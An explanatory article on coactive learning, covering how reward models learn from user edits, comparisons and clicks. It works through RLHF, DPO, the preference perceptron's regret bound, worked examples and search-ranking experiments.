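# Learning rewards from improvements: coactive learning, user edits and comparative language feedback

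## What an improvement tells a learning system

In reward learning, a machine learning system estimates from people's behavior how good they would find its possible outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write the goal as a formula, as with writing a good email. Its best-known use is in training chatbots, for which paid annotators compare pairs of answers. But people also reveal their preferences without being asked, such as when they skip the first search result and click the fourth, or take a robot by the arm and steer it clear of a glass. In each case, the person improves somewhat on what the system provided. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) named this arrangement coactive learning. The system makes a proposal, the user returns an improved version, and the system learns that the improved version is preferable to its proposal.

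### One email, five kinds of feedback

Suppose a manager asks an AI writing assistant for an email that moves Tuesday's meeting with a client to Thursday. The draft gives the new date, but it runs to 150 words and apologises twice. The manager could respond in any of these ways:

| Feedback | What the manager does | What the system may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Gives the draft 3 out of 5 | How good the draft is, on this manager's own scale |
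| Choice between two outputs | Reads two drafts and picks one | The chosen draft is better, by an unknown amount |
| Demonstration | Writes the ideal email from scratch | This email is the best one, or close to it |
| Improved version | Cuts an apology and 50 words, then sends the email | The sent version is better than the draft |
| Verbal description of an improvement | Types "shorter and less apologetic" | Better emails lie in that direction, at an unknown distance |

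Only a score puts a number on the draft, but people use numbers very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators' rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they compared items in pairs (rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923) than when they scored them (0.714 to 0.870).

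Choosing is more reliable than scoring, but it is not always quicker. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the eight participants agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them, but comparing was not significantly faster because it roughly doubles the reading. People also still disagree when they choose. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and their pairwise agreement was 71.4%.

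A choice also doesn't show how much better the winner is. In an example from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), evaluators always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its merits. A wins most of the comparisons, even though B's average value is higher, at 4.

Demonstrations require the most work from a person. A manager who has to write the ideal email from scratch, for example, has no use for the assistant. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

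How much effort it takes to produce an improved version is less settled. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, corrections take relatively high effort and depend on the evaluator's skill. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) likewise says that coactive feedback leads to faster learning than a simple choice but takes more mental effort. That is a fair description of an annotator who edits on request, but the manager has to send the email and would make the same edits if no system were learning from them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) argues for edits on this basis, since users edit because they need the result, whereas developers usually have to pay people to make comparisons.

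Even for paid annotators, giving detailed feedback on long texts can take only a little more effort than choosing between them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds to choose and also mark the good and bad passages. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and every rewrite made a new pair of a worse and a better version, so one session yielded 10.4 training pairs on average instead of one.

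A verbal description of an improvement takes little effort to give and can convey a lot of information, but people speak imprecisely, and the system has to work out what their words imply about the reward. Researchers who use such descriptions to teach robots call them comparative language feedback.

### Better is not best

The manager's edit is evidence that the sent email is better than the draft, but not that it is the best one possible, since the manager may have stopped once it was good enough. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) likewise assumes that people who edit AI drafts fix some errors but are unlikely to rewrite the whole text into its ideal form. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) models the user as picking the best option from the limited set that browsing or a little thought turns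 up. If a search engine returns documents A, B, C and D in that order and the user clicks B and D, the ranking B, D, A, C would probably have served the user better, but a still better document may be on a page the user never opened.

The distinction affects how a developer should train on the data. One could treat the edited email as a demonstration and train the assistant to imitate it. Misra and colleagues warn that if users improve drafts only partway, imitation can settle on outputs that are still far from the best. The weaker reading, that the edited version is preferable to the original, remains true in that case. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), some robotics researchers treat a corrected motion as a demonstration, while others would infer only that it is better than the motion it replaced.

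### Reward, features and regret

A little notation makes the weaker reading exact. The context $x$ is what the system receives, here the manager's request and whatever else the assistant can see, such as a calendar. The proposal $y$ is what it produces in response. A reward function $R^*(x,y)$ measures how good the proposal is for this user; the coactive learning literature often calls it utility. The system never observes its values. If $\bar{y}$ is the improved version, the edit supplies only an inequality:

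$$R^*(x,\bar{y}) > R^*(x,y).$$

A perfect demonstration would supply $y^*$, the output with the highest reward of all.

To learn anything general from such inequalities, the system needs a way to describe proposals. A feature map $\phi(x,y)$ turns a context and a proposal into a list of numbers, and in the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Suppose an email's features are the number of apologies, the length in hundreds of words, and whether it states the new date (1 if it does, 0 if not), and the manager's weights, which the assistant does not know, are −0.5, −1 and 2. The draft, with two apologies, 150 words and the date, then has a reward of −1 − 1.5 + 2 = −0.5. The sent version, with one apology, 100 words and the date, has a reward of 0.5. If the best possible email has no apologies, 50 words and the date, its reward is 1.5.

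The system's estimate of the reward function is called its reward model. In this example, the edit changed two features at once, so the assistant cannot tell whether the manager minds the apologies, the length, or both. It also learns nothing about the date, because both versions state it. To separate the features, the assistant needs more edits in other contexts. The preference perceptron, the first algorithm for coactive learning, gathers this evidence by adding the difference between the two versions' features to its weights.

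Regret measures how well such a system does over time. It is the average reward lost by showing the system's proposals instead of the best possible outputs over $T$ rounds:

$$\mathrm{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R^*(x_t,y^*_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t)\big).$$

The first draft has a regret of 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. If the next draft, for a similar request, falls short of the best by 0.5, the average regret over the two rounds is 1.25. The manager's edits do not reduce this average, because regret depends on what the system proposed, not on what the manager finally sent. Nobody can compute regret in practice, because doing so requires the true rewards. Theorists use it to prove that an algorithm's proposals approach the best ones even though the algorithm receives only inequalities.

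### The standard method: fitting a reward to comparisons

Most reward learning for language models starts from choices between two outputs. Because people who choose are inconsistent, the learner needs a model of how often the better output wins. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

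Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The sent email's reward is 1 higher than the draft's, so a person with the manager's tastes would pick the sent email with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. The best email's reward is 2 higher than the draft's, which raises the probability to about 88%. Adding 10 to every reward would not change either probability. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, recommends testing a reward model on comparisons that were not used to train it and on the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure.

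Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this model to work. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the choices. They also allowed for a constant rate of human error, since people sometimes choose wrongly even when the difference is extreme. For language models the procedure usually has three phases. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then sample two answers to each prompt, ask annotators which is better, and fit a reward model, typically a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one, the fitting minimises the average of

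$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high estimated reward, with a penalty for drifting from the first-phase model. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training, as Lambert notes. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

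Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They began from a known result about the last phase. The language model that best trades reward against the penalty gives each output its original probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives

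$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad g_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

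Training minimises the average of this loss over a dataset of prompts, each with a winner and a loser. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to output $y$ in context $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. The term $g_w$ compares the winner's probability under the two models, and $g_l$ does the same for the loser. At the start the models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that the winner wins is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ = 0.5, if training then triples the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to a third, the predicted chance rises to 75% and the loss falls to 0.29. Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, most of all for the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

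An edit fits this loss directly, with the edited version as the winner and the draft as the loser. But the statistics of the data differ from those in ordinary RLHF, where a language model writes both answers. In an edited pair, the user wrote one of them, and Misra and colleagues point out that this difference changes both the theory and the practical results. Edited pairs call for some caution because Lambert reports that preference training works best on text from the model being trained or a closely related one, and only the draft is sure to meet that condition.

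### Who finds the better option

Coactive learning is a form of online learning, in which a system acts in rounds and receives feedback after each one. Related problems borrow their terms from slot machines, so an option is an "arm" and trying it is "pulling" it. A multi-armed bandit algorithm pulls one arm and observes its reward, as if the manager scored the one draft on the screen. In learning from expert advice, the algorithm picks one option and then sees the rewards of all of them, as if the manager had scored every email the assistant could have written. A dueling bandit algorithm pulls two arms and learns which is better. In coactive learning, the system pulls one arm and the user responds with a better one. Shivaswamy and Joachims place coactive learning between bandits and experts because each round gives information about two options, but no numeric reward for either.

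Dueling bandits are the most similar setting. The system generates both answers and the person only chooses between them. Tucker and colleagues describe conventional RLHF as a case of this. If both drafts apologise twice, the manager can't show a dislike of apologies by choosing between them. The system has to find good options by itself, which means trying outputs that may be bad, and the user has to read them. By deleting an apology, the manager guides this exploration, showing the assistant a kind of email that it might not have tried for a long time.

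Theory supports this, with qualifications. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports that the lowest achievable total regret in the basic dueling problem after $n$ rounds is of order $(K/\Delta)\log n$, where $K$ is the number of arms and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between any two arms. If every possible email is an arm, $K$ is enormous. An algorithm that applies what it learns from one email to similar ones can do much better, but Tucker and colleagues argue that even with a linear reward, dueling feedback can require excessive exploration when there are many possible outputs and many features. The corresponding guarantee for coactive learning doesn't depend on the number of outputs or features, but it does depend on how good the user's improvements are.

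Much work on online RLHF has accordingly gone into deliberate exploration, such as adding a bonus for uncertain answers, as *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts. Such exploration may be less necessary than it seemed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that under the Bradley-Terry model, a system that follows its current best estimate also achieves regret that grows only logarithmically, though the bound includes an exponential factor. The user's guidance is also limited to what the user edits. If a manager corrects the spelling but leaves the apologies in, the assistant will learn about spelling but not that the apologies should go.

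## Learning a ranking from improved rankings: the preference perceptron

Coactive learning was developed largely with web search in mind. A search engine has to put documents in order, and ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so no user could score them all or write down the best one. But a click on a lower result suggests a better order. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) introduced the preference perceptron, a short algorithm that learns from such improvements, and proved that its average regret approaches zero if the improvements are good enough. Shivaswamy and Joachims built the coactive learning model around this algorithm in 2012 and added more variants and experiments in 2015.

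### The algorithm

The system estimates the reward of a proposal as $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $w$ is its current guess at the user's weights. All the weights start at zero. Each round $t$ then has four steps:

1. The system receives a context $x_t$, such as a query.
2. It shows the proposal $y_t$ with the highest estimated reward, $w_t\cdot\phi(x_t,y_t)$.
3. The user returns an improved version $\bar{y}_t$.
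4. The system adds the difference in features to its weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t).$$

The developer has no step size or other setting to tune. If the user accepts the proposal as it is, the difference is zero and the weights stay the same.

Step 2 requires finding the best of millions of rankings, but a suitable feature map reduces it to sorting. In the search experiments of Shivaswamy and Joachims, a list of numbers describes each document and its match to the query. The features of a ranking are the sum of these lists for the top five documents, with the list in position $i$ divided by $\log(i+1)$ so that higher positions count for more. For any weights, the ranking with the highest estimated reward puts the documents in order of their own weighted sums, highest first. When a user moves a document up, the update shifts the weights towards that document's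 features and away from those of the documents it displaced.

The name comes from the perceptron, an early classification algorithm that also learns by adding and subtracting features. The preference perceptron needs only a better answer than its own, whereas the classical version needs the correct answer whenever it makes a mistake. Its guarantee limits the reward lost through mistakes rather than the number of mistakes. The underlying idea is that a learner's steps only need to point partly in the ideal direction on average. Shivaswamy and Joachims trace this idea to work by Polyak and Tsypkin in 1973.

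### How good an improvement has to be

If users made only negligible improvements, the system could go on showing poor rankings indefinitely. The theory therefore needs a measure of how much each improvement achieves. Feedback is strictly α-informative if it always closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the proposal and the best possible output:

$$R^*(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(R^*(x_t,y^*_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t)\big), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

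In the earlier email example, the draft had a reward of −0.5, the sent version 0.5 and the best possible email 1.5. The manager's edit closed half the gap between the draft and the best possible email, so it satisfies the condition for any $\alpha$ up to 0.5.

Real users will not meet such a condition every time. A slack variable $\xi_t$ records by how much a piece of feedback misses it:

$$R^*(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t) \;=\; \alpha\,\big(R^*(x_t,y^*_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t)\big) - \xi_t.$$

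With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the manager has to improve the draft by 1 to meet the condition. If the manager removes one apology and nothing else, the improvement is 0.5 and the slack is 0.5. If the manager accidentally deletes the new date, the reward falls by 2 and the slack is 3. The 2012 paper allowed only slacks of zero or more. In the 2015 version, which the equation above follows, a slack can also be negative. A perfect rewrite of the draft would then have a slack of −1, which could offset a poor edit in another round.

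A third version, expected α-informative feedback, requires the condition to hold only on average over the responses a user might give. Individual clicks may then be mistaken, as long as clicking leads to enough improvement on average.

The preference perceptron doesn't use $\alpha$, which appears only in the analysis. The guarantee holds for every value of $\alpha$, so a theorist can choose the one that gives the lowest bound. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves less slack, but the bound then divides by a smaller number.

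### Why regret shrinks

Let $B$ be an upper limit on the length of any feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ (the papers write $R$), where length means the square root of the sum of the squares, written $\|\cdot\|$. The average regret of the preference perceptron after $T$ rounds then satisfies

$$\mathrm{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2B\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}.$$

The first term is the average slack divided by $\alpha$. The second is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Neither term depends on the number of possible outputs or the number of features.

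The proof is short. Write $\delta_t = \phi(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$ for what the system adds to its weights in round $t$. After $T$ rounds the weights are the sum of these differences, so their product with the user's true weights is

$$w_*\cdot w_{T+1} \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_*\cdot\delta_t \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R^*(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t)\big).$$

This is the total improvement that the user has made. The next step limits how long the weight vector can become. Expanding the square gives

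$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 \;=\; \|w_t\|^2 + 2\,w_t\cdot\delta_t + \|\delta_t\|^2.$$

This step relies on $y_t$ being the maximizer. The quantity $w_t\cdot\delta_t$ is the estimated reward of the user's version minus that of the proposal. It can't be positive, because the system proposed the option with the highest estimate. The last term is at most $4B^2$, because two vectors of length at most $B$ are at most $2B$ apart. The squared length therefore grows by at most $4B^2$ per round, which gives $\|w_{T+1}\| \le 2B\sqrt{T}$.

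By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The total improvement is therefore at most $2B\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$. Substituting the definition of α-informative feedback for each improvement yields

$$\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R^*(x_t,y^*_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;\le\; 2B\,\|w_*\|\sqrt{T},$$

and moving the slack to the right and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound. In plain terms, $T$ improvements can add up to no more than a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average improvement has to shrink. If users always close at least a fixed fraction of the gap, the gap has to shrink too. The same argument, applied to averages, bounds the expected regret under expected α-informative feedback.

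### A worked example

Suppose a news app recommends one of the same three articles every day. Each article has two features, how much it covers politics and how much it covers science. Article A is pure politics, (1, 0), article B is about science policy, (0.7, 0.7), and article C is pure science, (0, 1). The reader's true weights are (0.6, 0.8), so the rewards are 0.6 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.8 for C. The app starts with zero weights, so all three tie, and it happens to show A.

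| Round | Estimated rewards of A, B, C | Shown | Reader returns | Regret | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | A | C | 0.38 | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | −1, 0, 1 | C | B | 0.18 | (−0.3, 0.7) |
| 3 | −0.3, 0.28, 0.7 | C | B | 0.18 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.56, 0.4 | B | B | 0 | (0.4, 0.4) |

The first update overshoots. Because the reader preferred science to politics once, the app's weights imply that politics is bad, and undoing this takes two corrections. The final weights are not proportional to the true ones, and they score A and C equally although the reader prefers C. But they put B first, which is enough for low regret.

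The average regret over the four rounds is 0.185. The reader closed 0.2 of the 0.38 gap in the first round, or 53%, and the whole gap in each later round, so the feedback is strictly α-informative with $\alpha$ = 0.53. Since all the vectors have length at most 1, the bound is $3.8/\sqrt{T}$, or 1.9 after four rounds. If we set $\alpha$ = 1 instead, the first round has a slack of 0.18, the others have none, and the bound drops to 1.05. This is still far above 0.38, the worst regret possible in a single round. The bound describes how regret falls over many rounds, but it is too loose to be of much use for the first few.

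Most of the looseness comes from the proof's limit on the length of the weight vector. The reader's improvements add up to 0.56, and the final weight vector has a length of 0.57, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step loses almost nothing. But the proof allows a length of up to 3.46 after three rounds. The vector stays much shorter because the reader keeps overruling the app's estimates. In round 2, the app rated C above B by 1 and the reader disagreed, which cut the squared length from 2 to 0.58.

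The example also shows why the algorithm needs the maximizer. If the app showed A every day regardless of its weights, the reader could return C every day. The weights would grow to $(-T, T)$, their length would grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, and the regret would stay at 0.38 per round.

### Four variants

Shivaswamy and Joachims derived further algorithms from standard online optimization methods by replacing the gradient (the direction of steepest change) with the feature difference. The table gives the guarantees when there is no slack, where $d$ is the number of features.

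| Variant | Guarantee without slack | Requirement or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $2B\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{k}/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$ | One update every $k$ rounds |
| Exponentiated | $S\,(2\log d + \tfrac12)/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$ | Size $S$ of the largest feature and number of rounds, both in advance |
| Convex | Of order $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$, for a convex loss | A projection after every update |
| Second-order | Of order $d\log(T)/T$ for fixed $\alpha$, for a strongly convex loss | A $d \times d$ matrix and a projection that takes time of order $d^3$ |

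The batch version suits a busy search engine that can't change its weights after every click. In theory it may need $k$ times as many rounds to reach the same regret. In simulations with updates every 10, 20 or 50 rounds, the slowdown was much smaller than this.

The exponentiated version multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the feature difference, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It learns quickly when only a few features matter. Suppose there are 10,000 features with values between −1 and 1, and the user cares about one of them. A feature vector can then have a length of 100, so the ordinary perceptron's bound is $200/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$, while the exponentiated version's is about $19/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. The exponentiated version's weights can't be negative, so a developer has to include a sign-flipped copy of every feature that the user might dislike. In the experiments,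 it did slightly better than the ordinary perceptron early on and about equally well later. It used a step size that shrank over time, for which Shivaswamy and Joachims proved no guarantee.

The other two change the measure of success. Ordinary regret treats one ranking that falls short by 2 the same as two rankings that each fall short by 1, but a user may mind the single bad ranking more. The convex version handles any loss that rises with the shortfall at a constant or increasing rate, up to some maximum slope, even if the system never observes the loss. It takes smaller steps over time and moves the weights back into a fixed region whenever they leave it. Its bound counts only positive slack, so an unusually good improvement in one round no longer makes up for a bad one in another.

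If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some parabola, regret can fall much faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Shivaswamy and Joachims conjectured a rate of $\log(T)/T$ in 2012 and proved it in 2015 for a second-order version of the algorithm. After 10,000 rounds, $1/\sqrt{T}$ is 0.01 and $\log(T)/T$ is 0.0009. The second-order version keeps a matrix of the directions in which feedback has already moved the weights and takes smaller steps along them. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary regret, which is linear and so has no curvature, but ordinary regret improved in the same way in noise-free simulations. With noisy feedback, the advantage disappeared in web search and shrank for films, as one would expect when slack dominates the bound.

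### The fastest possible rate

For ordinary regret, no algorithm can improve on $1/\sqrt{T}$ in general, even when the user always returns the best output. For any given algorithm, the proof constructs a user for whom it fails. Each round has two possible outputs, −1 and +1, and its own feature, which no other round uses. The true weight on that feature has size $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the opposite sign to the algorithm's choice, so the algorithm is wrong every time and loses $2/\sqrt{T}$ per round. The perceptron's bound, with $\alpha$ and both lengths equal to 1, is also $2/\sqrt{T}$.

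This construction needs as many features as there are rounds, so nothing learned in one round helps in the next. A real search engine has a fixed list of features and serves millions of queries. Shivaswamy and Joachims ended their 2015 paper by asking whether better algorithms exist when the number of features is fixed.

Most of the progress beyond the perceptron's guarantee came from research on online inverse linear optimization, which studies almost the same problem: a learner recommends an option, sees which one an expert would have chosen, and has to infer the expert's weights. Papers in this field count total regret instead of the average, and by that measure the perceptron's guarantee is of order $\sqrt{T}$. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) reached order $d\log T$ with a second-order method whose computing time per round does not grow with $T$, though it still needs a computationally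 demanding projection. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) removed the projection. The weights don't need to stay within a fixed region, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the top-ranked option unchanged.

Total regret of order $d\log T$ still grows without limit as $T$ increases. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved that an algorithm's total regret can stay below a fixed multiple of $d$ however long it runs. An AI system found this main result from a single prompt. Like earlier second-order methods, the paper's algorithm takes long steps in unexplored directions and short steps in familiar ones, but it shortens the steps faster. With a single feature, its squared step lengths fall roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which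 have a finite sum. Under the usual rule they fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

A version of the same construction with $d$ features shows that the best possible total is of order $\sqrt{d}$. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) was the first to reach it, but its method has no known polynomial limit on running time, and its analysis requires the expert to choose perfectly. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gave an algorithm that needs a practical amount of computation and keeps total regret below $13\sqrt{d}$ for vectors of length at most 1. The algorithm goes back to taking longer steps in a familiar direction once its estimate has moved far from where it learned about that direction.

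These last results carry over to coactive learning because the methods of Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues only require the returned option to be at least as good as the recommended one. They measure regret against the returned option. If the feedback is strictly α-informative, dividing this regret by $\alpha$ bounds the regret against the best option, which is at most $13\sqrt{d}/(\alpha T)$ on average. With 100 features, this bound drops below the perceptron's after about 4,200 rounds. The answer to the 2015 question is therefore yes, though the perceptron has the better guarantee for short runs.

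### Experiments with simulated users

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the preference perceptron with simulated users on two public datasets. The first, from Yahoo, contains web queries and documents, with relevance labels from 0 to 4. The second, MovieLens, contains a million ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people. The researchers used data from half of these people to compute features for each film. The other half served as new users, to whom the system recommended one film at a time.

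The researchers needed true rewards to compute regret. For these they used a weighted sum of the features fitted to the relevance labels, and another fitted to each person's film ratings. In the first set of experiments, the simulated users gave strictly α-informative feedback according to these rewards. A searcher went down the list until finding five documents that would close the required fraction of the gap if moved to the top. A film viewer returned the worst film that still met the condition.

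Regret fell substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds and approached zero on both datasets. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 0.1 slowed learning, but by much less than the factor of ten in the bound. One reason is that the simulated searchers often improved the ranking more than $\alpha$ required, since moving five documents can easily close more than a tenth of the gap. Regret also converged to zero when the 2015 experiments mixed random responses with good ones, so that the feedback was $\alpha$-informative only on average.

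A second set of experiments used feedback with noise that never averages out. The searchers looked at the top ten documents and moved the five with the highest relevance labels to the top. No weighted sum of the features reproduces the labels exactly, so some of these "improvements" lowered the reward that the researchers treated as true. Average regret in web search therefore levelled off above zero, as the slack term predicts. Regret was slightly higher when searchers inspected 25 documents instead of ten. Shivaswamy and Joachims attribute this to errors in the labels, because a searcher who picks the five highest labels from a longer list is more likely to pick documents whose labels are too high.

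The main baseline was a ranking SVM, a standard method that fits weights to all the preference pairs collected so far, retrained whenever the data had grown by 10%. With noisy feedback, the perceptron had significantly lower regret over most of the run on both datasets. Without noise, it did much better on films and about equally well in web search. It was also much faster. In the 2012 web search experiment, the perceptron took around 30 minutes and the SVM about 20 hours on the same machine. On films the difference was smaller, with the perceptron taking around 125 seconds per user and the SVM 260.

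Shivaswamy and Joachims compared the perceptron, which learns from better rankings supplied by the user, with a dueling bandit algorithm, which has to find better rankings itself. The bandit algorithm moved its weights slightly in a random direction, merged the old and new rankings into one list, and used the searcher's response to decide whether to keep the change. Even against the best of 25 settings for the bandit algorithm, the perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what the bandit algorithm achieved after about 28,000. Shivaswamy and Joachims attributed the difference to the user's guidance. The perceptron's advantage over better dueling methods is probably smaller, since random changes are a crude way to explore.

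All of these users followed rules that the researchers wrote, and in the noise-free experiments those rules guaranteed what the theorem assumes. The experiments are good evidence that the algorithm learns quickly from α-informative feedback, but they can't show that people provide such feedback, which is why Shivaswamy and Joachims also studied real clicks.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof relies on the reward being a weighted sum of known features. If a user's taste has another form, some of their genuine improvements will look like mistakes under any choice of weights, and the slack will never disappear. This happened with the Yahoo labels. Better features can reduce the problem, but someone has to design them. In an email, for example, tact is harder to measure than the number of apologies. Tucker and colleagues later extended coactive learning to nonlinear models.

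The system also has to find the proposal with the highest estimated reward. Small errors in this search weaken the bound only slightly. If the estimate for the proposal shown is always within $\varepsilon$ of the highest, the squared length of the weights grows by at most $4B^2 + 2\varepsilon$ per round, and the $2B$ in the bound becomes $\sqrt{4B^2 + 2\varepsilon}$. With $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is an increase of 12%. But the weights may grow over time, and the estimated rewards with them, so a search that always falls 5% short of the highest estimate can make larger and larger absolute errors. The proof then guarantees nothing. For rankings, the system can find the highest estimate exactly by sorting the documents, but no system can check every possible email. Shivaswamy and Joachims point to work by Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) that extends coactive learning to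 approximate maximization.

Persistent slack leaves persistent regret that a better algorithm can't always remove. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) gives a simple example in which the options in every round are −1, 0 and 1. One user wants the highest number and another wants the lowest, but both always return 0. Because their feedback is identical, no algorithm can ever tell them apart, and for at least one of them its expected regret averages at least 1 per round. In the terms of coactive learning with $\alpha$ = 1, the slack is also 1 in every round, and the perceptron's bound approaches the same value.

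## Biased clicks and the cost of the user's effort

After their simulations, Shivaswamy and Joachims used the clicks of real people to test whether users supply the improvements that coactive learning assumes.

### Do clicks improve a ranking?

The clicks came from a study by Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*. Undergraduates answered ten questions, starting from Google. Five questions asked for a particular web page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. Of 22 recruits, 16 produced usable eye-tracking data. About a third of the students saw Google's normal results, a third saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list in reverse order. None suspected manipulation.

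Students often rephrased their query before finding an answer, and made 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question on average. Shivaswamy and Joachims turned each sequence of queries and clicks into one piece of feedback. They used the ranking for the first query as the proposal, and made the improved version by moving every result the student clicked during the sequence to the top.

Five other students then ranked the results from each sequence by relevance. For questions about a particular page, they also had the correct answer. The researchers converted these ranks to scores from 0 to 5 and added up the scores of each list's top ten results, giving more weight to higher positions. By this measure, the inferred ranking was better than the original in about 60% of queries and worse in about 10%. The two scored the same in the remaining 30%, nearly always because the student had clicked only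 the top result or nothing at all. The feedback was accurate in all three conditions. A poor ranking makes good results harder to find, but it is also easier to improve.

This finding supports the basic assumption of coactive learning, though the study's method favoured clicks by including results that students found only after rephrasing their queries. A search engine that learns from a single page of results would get less help. The study also tested whether the ranking improved, but not whether the feedback was α-informative, which the perceptron's guarantee requires.

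### How a good ranking comes undone

People tend to click what is at the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues found that students clicked highly ranked links more often even when other summaries they had read were more relevant, and called this trust bias. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, saw the effect of position on a search engine for academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but when the engine moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, they clicked it more often than they clicked the fifth.

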